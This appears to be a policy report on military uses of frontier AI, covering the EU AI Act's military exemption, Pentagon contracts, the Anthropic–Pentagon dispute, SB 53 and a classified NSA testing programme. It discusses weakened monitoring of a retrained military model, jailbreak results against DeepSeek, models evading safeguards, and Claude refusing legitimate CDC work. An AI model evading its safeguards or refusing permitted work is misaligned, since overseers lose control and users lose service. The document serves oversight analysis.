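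If the Pentagon were the only customer and the developer supplied nothing in Europe, the Act could apply only if people in the EU used a system's output, and Article 2(3) would still exempt an exclusively military use. If the French ministry trained the model itself for its own use, it would probably have none of the Act's duties for model providers on either reading, because it would not be supplying the model to anyone in the course of business.

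If the developer sells the model to both the ministry and the public, the model duties apply in full, while the ministry's military use remains exempt. Giving the ministry a special version might not free the developer from those duties for that version, because the European Commission treats anything a developer does to a model after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. A copy that the developer retrained to refuse fewer military requests would therefore still be the same model, and in principle the developer's risk assessment should cover it. The ministry would probably object on national security grounds, which could leave the AI Office knowing very little about the military copy even if it knew a great deal about the public chatbot.

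Some companies already sell to both military and civilian customers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November 2026. Both companies had signed agreements with the Pentagon the year before, which evidently did not prevent the Commission from questioning them.

A test based on purpose is awkward to apply to a training run because the developer may not know who its customers will be. Cedar Flat's developer has to notify the Commission before training, but it might have only a defence customer at that point and decide to sell to hospitals a year later. From then on, it would have to comply with the model rules under any reading of the exemption.

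### Is the exemption a loophole?

Some critics think this would be too late. A system built only for the military does not go through the Act's checks on risk management, data and cybersecurity. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi argues in *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Tech Policy Press) that if such a system later enters the civilian market, regulators cannot fully examine how its developers collected the data, trained the models or chose their assumptions.

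The defence side replies, in the same article, that military AI is already subject to procurement, certification and operational standards. These are "de facto mandatory", since a company that ignores them will not win the contract. This is a good answer to the claim that military AI has no oversight, but a weaker one to Ajanovic, because an army tests whether a system meets the army's own needs. A ministry buying image analysis software has good reason to check that it can find a tank in bad weather, but little reason to check whether it would work equally well on patients of different ages. The standards also give outsiders no right to see the results.

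The seriousness of the problem depends largely on whether the developer documented its data and tests properly from the start. If it did, a civilian regulator could still examine those records years later. Under the narrow reading of Article 2(3), the developer of a general-purpose model would have to keep such records even while the military was its only customer, which would remove much of the problem for these models. Ajanovic's argument is stronger for a specialised military system, which the exemption clearly covers.

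Other civil society groups worry more about governments than about companies. Verfassungsblog lists the European Disability Forum and the Center for Democracy and Technology among the critics, who fear that security agencies will rely on the exemption for purposes such as border management. Member states have not agreed on a definition of national security, and Vogiatzoglou regards the Pegasus spyware scandal as a bad precedent for how broadly governments might interpret the term. Judges can use the Court's definition to reject an excessive claim, but only if someone discovers the system and brings a case.

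Vogiatzoglou doubts that the exemption will be used much in practice. Security agencies often depend on commercial suppliers, and a supplier with both civilian and military customers would need to develop one version that complied with the Act and another that did not, which might not be profitable. The supplier could instead sell the compliant version to everyone, since recital 24 lets armies use civilian systems. This makes the exemption even less important for ordinary office software. But the Pentagon asked for a model that rarely refuses, and a European ministry that wanted the same thing would have a reason to pay for a separate version.

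### What changed in 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) amended the AI Act from July 27, 2026. It did not change the military exemption, the research exemption in Article 2(6) or the main duties of model developers. The rules on models therefore kept their original dates. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the duties began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission could enforce them, including with fines, from August 2, 2026. Developers of models released before the duties began have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

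The amendments delayed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Until December 2027, a civilian supplier of recruitment software has few of the duties that a military supplier avoids through the exemption. The Act's bans on certain uses already apply to civilian systems. From December 2, 2026, the amendments also ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

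Lawmakers also gave the AI Office more power over AI systems made by the same company as the general-purpose model they are built on, which would include many popular chatbots. The AI Office can order access to such a system, inspect it remotely, enter the company's premises in the EU, examine records, and seal rooms during an inspection. If a company refuses to cooperate, the AI Office can impose a penalty of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or worldwide turnover for each day of delay. It must publish its decisions on breaches, except for confidential information.

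These powers would be easier to use at an ordinary data centre than at one on a military base. If a developer ran its public chatbot from a French army base, the Act would apply to the chatbot, but the ministry could argue that the base was not the developer's premises. An inspection that involved a public authority's data or AI system would also need help from the national regulator. The AI Office might avoid the problem by testing the chatbot over a network connection. Checking how the developer protected the hardware would be harder, because the Office's staff would have to enter the base.

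### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its own AI treaty for signature in September 2024. Article 3 of the treaty excludes all matters relating to national defence, without the EU Act's test of whether a system has an exclusively military purpose.

The convention treats national security differently from defence. Countries do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, but those activities must still respect democratic institutions and international law, including human rights law. Verfassungsblog criticises even this exception, because the European Convention on Human Rights does not exclude national security from its scope. Someone harmed by an intelligence agency's AI system could therefore still bring a human rights case if they found out about the system.

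The AI convention also has no compute threshold and no specific duties for developers of frontier models. It gives each country considerable freedom in how it applies the principles to private companies. Even if a country ignored both exceptions and applied the convention to its army, a regulator would still need a domestic law or something like the EU Act to demand Cedar Flat's test results.

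## Defence cloud and model contracts

The EU's military exemption depends on how a customer uses a model. In the United States, the contract often matters more because it can determine who can observe the model in use, who may test it and what they may publish. The Pentagon runs most of its frontier AI on computing power rented from commercial cloud companies and pays developers for the models.

### How the Pentagon buys computing power and models

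The main cloud contract is the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability. The Pentagon awarded it in December 2022 to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which compete for orders worth up to $9 billion in total. A command that needs to store and analyse drone footage, for example, describes the job and chooses one of the four to supply the computing at the required level of secrecy. The Pentagon had planned to use a single supplier but cancelled that contract in 2021 after a long legal fight. Outsiders know the overall spending limit and the names of the companies, but much less about individual orders, because classified ones do not appear in public procurement records.

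The Pentagon can also buy models directly from developers or get them through another contractor. Its July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were for prototypes, and most ordinary procurement rules do not cover such contracts. Anthropic's Claude was the first frontier model to reach classified government networks, through a partnership with Palantir and Amazon, according to Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*. An officer could therefore be using Claude inside Palantir's software on Amazon's computers. If Claude gave a dangerously wrong answer, an inspector general might need records from all three companies to find out why.

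### Who can see what at each impact level

The Pentagon sorts cloud services into "impact levels" by the sensitivity of the data they hold. The levels are 2, 4, 5 and 6, because the department merged levels 1 and 3 into the others. Level 2 is for public and low-risk information, and an ordinary commercial cloud can qualify. Levels 4 and 5 are for sensitive but unclassified information, such as maintenance plans. Level 5 also covers unclassified national security systems, and the cloud company must keep this data apart from that of customers outside the federal government. Level 6 is for information classified up to secret. Top secret work follows separate rules and has no impact level.

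Secret and top secret clouds have no connection to the public internet. To install a new model, staff have to check the files and copy them to the closed network. The developer cannot then log in from its own office to see how well the model is working.

| Level | Cloud company | Model developer | Outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (public and low-risk data) | Runs the machines much as it would for any customer | May see requests if it runs the service and the contract allows it | Can test the same model if the public can use it |
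| 4 and 5 (sensitive unclassified data) | Runs the machines with vetted staff, and the contract limits their access to content | Sees what the contract allows, which may be only fault reports | Needs the Pentagon's permission and an account |
| 6 (up to secret) | Cleared staff can see how heavily customers use the machines, but not necessarily the content | Supplies the model and may see nothing afterwards | Needs a clearance, a need to know and a government sponsor |
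| Top secret | Much the same, with fewer people | Much the same | Much the same, sometimes with a further approval |

An impact level shows how well the cloud protects data, not whether a model behaves safely. In February 2026, OpenAI announced a "custom ChatGPT" for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal (OpenAI, *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026), but staff could not use it until the end of August. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, attributes the approval to months of security testing. A security tester might confirm that nobody could steal a user's files without asking whether the model gave good advice about them.

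*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon, gives an unusually detailed account of what a developer can see after delivering a model. The account rests largely on a sworn statement by an Anthropic executive, which the government did not rebut. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Once Anthropic had given a model to the Pentagon or its main contractor, it could not read the prompts, change the model or shut it down. Unlike an ordinary software update, each new version of Claude was a whole new model, which the cloud companies and the Pentagon tested before approving. Anthropic answered their questions but did not run or supervise the tests.

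### Why a test of the public model may not carry over

Anthropic trains the public version of Claude to behave well, and separate software monitors for harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. Customers also agree to a usage policy. Claude Gov had its own training and a looser usage policy. Its monitoring software gave each prompt a risk score but could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores.

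Small changes in several layers of safeguards can add up to a large difference. Suppose, with invented figures, that evaluators send a public chatbot 1,000 dangerous requests. The model answers 20 and a filter blocks 18 of those answers, so two reach the user. The developer then retrains a copy for the Pentagon, which has asked for a model that rarely refuses. The copy answers 400 of the same requests, and its monitoring only logs them, so all 400 answers reach the user. The evaluators' report would be accurate for the public chatbot but would understate the number of dangerous answers reaching users of the military version by a factor of 200.

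Some of those 400 answers might be what the customer wanted. By January 2026 Anthropic's policy for defence customers permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. A military model might fail an acceptance test if it refused to help a cyber unit, even though a public chatbot would fail a safety test for helping a stranger break into a power company's network. Evaluators of the military model would need different questions, such as whether it stays within an authorised target.

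The risk also depends on the model's tools and data. A model that summarises news articles well may misread an intelligence report full of abbreviations that were rare in its training data. The mistake is more serious if the summary goes straight into software for planning strikes, as it might in a system like Maven, which the Pentagon uses for command and intelligence work.

The military version of a model can pose less risk than the public one. In September 2026 an official told Vincent that GenAI.mil users could not build agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) or connect the models to their email. Anyone worried about agents would have found more to test in the public products. A model on a closed network also stays the same until someone replaces it, so a test result should remain valid for longer, provided the tools and data do not change. But the result may describe an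 older model than the one the public is using.

Tests of a public model's knowledge and skills should carry over best to a military version. If both versions come from the same training run and the public one can find serious flaws in software, the military one probably can too. Tests of how often the public model refuses or deceives are less reliable guides to the military version, because retraining can change those behaviours.

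### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited two uses of Claude, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without human intervention. The Pentagon did not at first treat these limits as a security problem. Its security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and gave it a top secret facility clearance while the limits were in force.

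The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted a clause that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. It was hard to reconcile calling Anthropic a danger to national security with treating it as essential to national security.

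Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation an hour later and said no military contractor could do any business with the company. The government later conceded in court that it had no legal basis for such a broad ban. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department also said contractors could still use Claude in work for other customers.

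The formal designation, dated March 3, relied on two laws, one from 2010 and one from 2018. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, gave the reasons in a four-page memorandum. He argued that the limits amounted to a veto over military operations, that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a conflict, and that the company had become increasingly hostile in the press. He later added that in December Anthropic had told the Pentagon to call for permission if it needed an exception. An Anthropic executive had also questioned Claude's use in a military operation, though Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to it.

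On March 9, Anthropic filed two lawsuits rather than one because the D.C. Circuit hears all challenges under the 2018 law. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim in the other case, which concerned the 2010 law. That law concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin found that it did not cover a supplier who openly insisted on contract terms. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. By then the government had stopped claiming that Anthropic could access a deployed model, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI.

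The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the Pentagon. In April it refused to suspend the designation and asked both sides whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas suggested that the model's unpredictability would still concern the Pentagon even if there was no kill switch. The government's lawyer put more weight on trust and the prospect of "new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

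On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The judges in the majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation.

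The 2018 law covers anyone who may "manipulate" a system, which the majority read as requiring no bad motive. CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in the case, criticises this reading in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for treating openly agreed licence terms like hostile acts. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented for similar reasons. She thought Congress had meant to stop deliberate subversion through deception, and that under the majority's reading any contractor willing to enforce a restriction the Pentagon considered unreasonable would count as a risk.

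The two rulings can both stand because they apply different laws, but they treat Claude's refusals very differently. Lin discussed one known case, in which Claude refused prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to solve the problem. An independent evaluator could have measured how often each version of Claude refuses legitimate government work.

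On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider the ruling, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as ongoing in November. Seventeen former officials, including former Director of National Intelligence Avril Haines, filed a supporting brief arguing that the ruling would let any administration punish a contractor that fell out of favour. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

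By September, the Pentagon had moved most of its classified work to other suppliers without waiting for the courts. Michael said relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because the leading developer changes so often. This is a good reason to have several suppliers, but it does not explain why Anthropic could not be one of them.

### What the other companies accepted

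OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic. It said that the Pentagon could use its models for all lawful purposes, but that the agreement ruled out domestic mass surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. OpenAI planned to run its own safety software and to involve staff with security clearances. In a leaked memo, Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater".

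OpenAI's written limits resemble the ones the Pentagon refused to accept from Anthropic. They seem to differ in who decides whether a use is allowed. If a contract permits all lawful uses and describes surveillance as unlawful, government lawyers will normally interpret it, whereas Anthropic wanted a prohibition that applied even if those lawyers approved. But OpenAI's plan could let the company see more of how the military uses its model than Anthropic could, which had no way to tell whether the Pentagon was following its stricter terms.

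Less is public about Google and xAI. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including Google, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, to put their AI on classified networks. The agreements were "for lawful operational use" (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). In February Hegseth had told Anthropic that no other vendor had ever raised Anthropic's concerns. Without the full contracts, outsiders cannot tell whether these companies obtained limits of their own, or whether any such limits would be enforceable.

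### Who should set the limits?

The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how the military fights. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. A commander also cannot easily plan an operation around software whose supplier might object halfway through. The D.C. Circuit majority agreed that balancing the risks was up to the President and the Secretary.

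Anthropic said that it based its limits on its knowledge of how its models behaved and failed, and it did not claim a right to make military decisions. It said that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough. It also argued that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible in surveillance, such as combining scattered records about millions of people. It offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if they could not agree.

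The disagreement about weapons is partly about whether Claude is reliable enough to choose targets. If it isn't, a realistic test should show that, and generals would have good reason to heed the results. Anthropic's prohibition was a crude substitute for such a test, though useful while nobody had published results. The argument for leaving the decision to the Pentagon is therefore stronger if the Pentagon tests its models well.

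Testing cannot settle the disagreement about surveillance, because people may object even if a model does it very well. Allowing "all lawful uses" is a weaker protection than it sounds, since the public often cannot see how officials interpret the law. For years after 2006, the National Security Agency collected Americans' phone records in bulk with the approval of the secret surveillance court. In 2015, after a leak revealed the programme, an appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised it. A company's contract is a poor way to fix this problem. Congress could set a limit that applied to every supplier, and its committees could ask for records to check that the limit was followed.

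The designation might also discourage developers from publishing bad news. Michael's memorandum counted Anthropic's hostile conduct in the press as part of the risk. A developer that found its model unreliable in combat might now hesitate to say so publicly, even though the D.C. Circuit decided that the Pentagon had not acted because of Anthropic's views on regulation.

### Testing inside the Pentagon

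Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to check whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. The office is independent of the programmes it examines and reports to both Congress and the Defense Secretary. In May 2025 Hegseth cut its staff from 94 to 46 and ended its contractor support. He called some of its work redundant and expected to save more than $300 million a year. The Army, Navy and Air Force still have their own testers, but they work for the services that want to use the equipment. The cuts came about two months before the Pentagon signed its agreements with the four frontier developers.

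The Pentagon tests commercial models. Before it approved a version of Claude, it and its cloud suppliers tested the model with prompts that imitated real tasks and compared its answers with those of people and other models. The weakness seems to be that there is no common standard. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* argues that the Pentagon has no standard, enforceable safety tests for AI and relies too much on tests led by vendors. It recommends that the department run its own tests before awarding a contract and repeat them after deployment, under conditions specific to each mission. For example, testers could measure how accurately a model identifies objects in satellite images, and whether it still follows the rules of engagement when someone has tampered with its data.

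The memo also recommends that the Pentagon test people and AI together. In an air combat programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, test pilots could override an AI that was flying the aircraft. They often did so too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics. Testing the AI alone would have missed this, just as it would miss the opposite mistake, in which a tired analyst accepts whatever the model suggests.

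In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a bill covering companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. The companies would have to tell the Pentagon about their security practices, who can reach their model weights, and any "concerning" behaviour, such as a model evading its safeguards or acting without instructions. They would have to report a national security incident, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours, and a serious flaw or concerning behaviour within seven days of recognising its importance. At least every 90 days, they would also have to confirm that their information was still accurate.

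Under the bill, the government could also learn a lot about the public models, because a developer often uses the same weights, staff and security for both. But the developers would be reporting on themselves. The bill's main duties concern information, and its security guidance would be voluntary. The reports would go to the Pentagon, so the public would benefit only if officials acted on them or Congress published something.

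The Pentagon's main AI office has become less open. The Chief Digital and AI Office became the Super Intelligence Office in autumn 2026, after President Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The new name did not change the law or the office's existing programmes. But the office's website now lists only its head and principal deputy, and no longer shows other senior posts. In late November, spokespeople would not say who ran Maven or how the office was currently organised, according to *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026).

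Congress and the military's own users need to know who is responsible when a system fails. The office removed the names by editing a website, so nobody had to classify them or justify the decision. However, a reorganisation can leave posts temporarily empty, and a list of names is less useful to an evaluator than a test report.

### How a federal contract can narrow California's disclosure law

California's SB 53 can apply to military models. A developer must publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one, and supplying the model to a customer generally counts as deployment. If the developer at Cedar Flat, the invented data centre, retrained its model to refuse fewer requests and delivered it to the Pentagon, it might have to publish a second report. It could argue that a prototype agreement was mainly for developing or evaluating the model,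 which SB 53 does not treat as deployment.

The developer could also redact the report on national security grounds. SB 53 requires developers to explain their redactions as far as secrecy allows, so readers would at least know that something was missing.

Under a separate clause that goes further, SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. The law does not require the developer to announce that it is relying on this clause, so the public might never learn that a report was due.

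The effect on safety reporting depends on the contract's wording. If the contract only forbids the developer to publish the Pentagon's test results, the developer can omit them and publish the rest of its report on the military version. If it forbids the developer to reveal that the military version exists, the duty to report and the duty of secrecy strictly conflict, and the developer publishes no report on that version. A contract could instead require the Pentagon's consent before the developer publishes any safety findings about the weights that the military version shares with the ordinary chatbot. If the Pentagon refused, the public could lose information about the chatbot. A court might be reluctant to accept this for a civilian product, but the clause is not limited to military ones.

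A contract could affect incident reports in the same way. If the developer needed the Pentagon's permission to discuss a failure on a military network and did not get it within SB 53's 15-day deadline, the developer could claim a strict conflict. On a closed network like the one that ran Claude Gov, the developer might not hear about the failure at all.

The federal laws and regulations that override state law are usually public. Under this clause, a developer and a contracting officer can override part of SB 53 in a contract that may be secret. The developer might not resist a secrecy term that also spared it from publishing an embarrassing result. But the Pentagon could instead write a contract that expressly preserved the developer's duties to California. The state could make the exception easier to check by requiring developers to tell its Attorney General whenever they rely on it, even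 if they could not disclose the contract.

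## The classified American programme for testing frontier models

A developer can become linked to national defence by letting the government test its model, even without a Pentagon contract. Until 2026 a small civilian office in the Commerce Department did much of this testing and published some of the results. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a classified test instead, and gave the main decision to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon agency that breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own. The models involved include commercial products that run in ordinary data centres.

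### A civilian tester that published its results

The civilian office is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Biden administration set up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and the Trump administration renamed in 2025. It cannot demand a model from anyone, so it relies on voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two in August 2024, giving CAISI's staff access to new models before and after release. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

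CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, shows what the public could learn from CAISI's work. It compared DeepSeek's models with American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. Anyone who doubted the DeepSeek result could download the model and test it. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, cited the evaluation in a June letter arguing for more such research, and sent a copy to the NSA's director.

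The office was weak even before the June order. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026). In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months without a public explanation, Collins reported in July (*Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*, 2026). The head of the office's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is now its acting director.

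Some public information about the tests had also disappeared by then. ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, a Reuters story, reports that the web page about the May agreements vanished later that month. The government did not explain why, but the link then led to CAISI's own site, so somebody may simply have been reorganising the pages.

### Where the report of a publication ban comes from

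On June 9, a week after President Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while agencies put the order into effect. The Journal relied on unnamed sources. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* repeats the Journal's account and names Sean Cairncross, the White House's National Cyber Director, as one of the officials. No public copy of the instruction seems to exist. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that numerous agencies were contributing to the President's AI agenda.

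According to ABC News, the Associated Press found in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and that Congress had been asking why since August. This confirms that the reports stopped, but not who stopped them or why. If officials meant to pause publication only until they had carried out the order, the pause has been surprisingly long, because they finished the main part by early August.

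CAISI has also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but a change in its informal reporting may matter more. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that political staff could soften or suppress a finding that embarrassed an AI company. Others hope that being closer to the President will bring CAISI more money, which would let it test more models. The extra testing would not help the public much if the results stayed inside the government.

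### What the June order set up

President Trump postponed an earlier version of the order in May, hours before the White House planned to announce it, according to CyberScoop. That draft gave the government up to 90 days with a new model, while some in the industry wanted 14. The signed order allows 30 days and adds the Commerce Secretary to the officials the testing agencies must consult, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

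Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), puts the Treasury, the NSA and CISA (the civilian cyber agency) in charge of testing and does not mention CAISI. The three agencies had 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also had to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides the threshold after consulting other officials. CISA is less able to act as a civilian counterweight because it has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center.

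The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework that lets a developer ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and help officials choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to receive the model early. A hospital group or a bank could then use the model to find weaknesses in its own software before criminals had access to it.

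The order counts the 30 days back from the planned release to the trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a wait before public release. It sets no limit on how long the partners have the model to themselves. If the government used its full 30 days and the partners then had the model for three weeks, everyone else would wait 51 days.

The order also rules out licensing, at least on its face. Nothing in the section on testing authorises a mandatory licence, permit or advance clearance for a new model. However, this only prevents officials from using that section as their legal basis for blocking a release. They keep any powers that other laws give them.

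### How a secret cyber test might work

The benchmark is classified, but public cyber benchmarks give a fair idea of the method. Testers give the model access to a computer and a task with a checkable result. The model might have to find a flaw in a program, write code that exploits the flaw, or cross a simulated company network to reach a hidden file. The testers repeat this over many tasks, calculate a score and compare it with the threshold.

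The score depends heavily on how they run the test. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a practice server on any one attempt, and that the attempts are independent. Its chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts is:

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92

The model would look nearly harmless to a tester who allowed one attempt, but given 50 attempts it would break into the system more than nine times out of ten. Real attackers can often try again, so allowing 50 attempts is usually more realistic, but it costs more. The NSA also has to decide which tools to give the model and whether to switch off its safeguards. Even if the agency published the threshold, outsiders could not interpret it without knowing these choices.

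In the invented case of the Cedar Flat data centre, the developer offers the government a new chatbot model, and the NSA decides that the model is covered. The developer gives the agency 30 days, then supplies the model to a few dozen hospitals and banks, then releases it to the public. The site, power supply and customers never have any connection with defence. The developer can still publish its own cyber tests, because the government does not own them, and California still requires a summary of the developer's risk assessments.

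However, the developer probably could not publish the NSA's score. If the agency found a danger that the developer's own tests had missed, the developer might have to either leave the finding out of the California report or redact it on national security grounds. The report could comply with state law and still omit the most important finding about the model. Without the programme, though, the government might not have found the danger at all.

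### The export directive and the unpublished framework

The Commerce Department had substantial power over access to AI models even without a licensing scheme. On June 12, ten days after the order, its export control bureau sent Anthropic a directive that led the company to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide within 90 minutes. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened a lawsuit over the testing framework, describes the directive as resting on an export power that the government had never used to control access to an AI model. At first, Anthropic could restore Mythos 5 only to trusted partners chosen by government agencies. The bureau lifted its controls on both models on June 30.

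The complaint also alleges that OpenAI privately agreed in late June to limit its newest models to partners the government had vetted. The plaintiff makes this claim "on information and belief", meaning they think it is true but may not yet have proof.

The June directive makes it harder to regard the framework as fully voluntary. A developer can legally refuse to give the NSA 30 days of access to its model, but it has to consider whether the Commerce Department might then suspend its product. Anthropic would probably consider this even if officials never made the threat, because the Pentagon had already declared it a supply chain risk over a contract term.

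In July the White House launched GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse where companies and agencies share newly discovered software flaws and coordinate repairs. The press release did not name the participating companies or give the terms. Congress has some influence over GOLD EAGLE because companies share this information under legal protections that were due to expire on September 30. A senior official acknowledged at the launch that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" if Congress did not renew them.

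On August 3 an unnamed White House official told reporters that the testing framework was complete but declined to describe it. The official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". According to Protect Democracy, the administration had shared the framework with selected AI companies but not with Congress or the public. Two days later, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that lawmakers were already criticising the administration's approach as "ad-hoc". The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

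### A lawsuit over a seven-page document

Protect Democracy is a nonprofit that campaigns and litigates against what it sees as authoritarian uses of government power. On August 7 it asked four agencies for the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the programme. It did not ask for the classified benchmark or the threshold. The agencies produced nothing, and it sued on September 1. Allen (2026) argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that frontier models should undergo rigorous testing, so the lawsuit challenges the programme's secrecy rather than the testing itself.

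Within two weeks, the White House science office released the first documents, 132 pages that were almost entirely redacted. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026), a critic of the AI industry, found little in them except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

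The two sides then reached an agreement, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. On October 30 the government nonetheless declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's letter and its list of what it was withholding, which came to 30 records and 60 pages:

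| Record | Pages | Date | Main reasons for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | July 31 | National security, a cyber information-sharing law, confidential government advice |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 7 | May 24 | Confidential government advice |
| 28 messages telling AI developers which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | June 25 to September 17 | National security, the same cyber law, business secrets |

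The first message on the list about trusted partners dates from June 25, five weeks before the framework, so officials were choosing who could use a covered model before they had finished the rules. The only record that the government identified as covering the programme's legal authority is a draft of an order, and the signed order cites no particular statute. This limited legal basis may be enough for a truly voluntary programme, since an agency needs little authority to test a model that a company freely offers, but it would be a serious weakness if the government used the framework to block a release.

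The national security claim is hard to reconcile with an official's statement in August that the framework was unclassified. The official may have been mistaken, or officials may have classified the framework later, which the rules allow even after someone has requested a document. The letter also says disclosure could cause "grave damage" to national security, wording that matches none of the three classification levels. A judge could ask the government to explain both points, but Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the government's claims by early November.

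The government has a better argument for hiding the names of the trusted partners. It says the names come from confidential customer lists, which the companies supplied for national security purposes. A public list could also show hackers which banks and power companies had a head start in fixing their software and which did not. But this would not justify hiding the criteria for choosing partners. A rural hospital could apply for early access if it knew the criteria, and hackers would gain little from them.

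### How far the NSA's role extends

The fullest public account of the NSA's work is *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, published by Axios on December 6 (VandeHei, 2026). VandeHei reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and sometimes slows them down. The administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", and VandeHei compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime.

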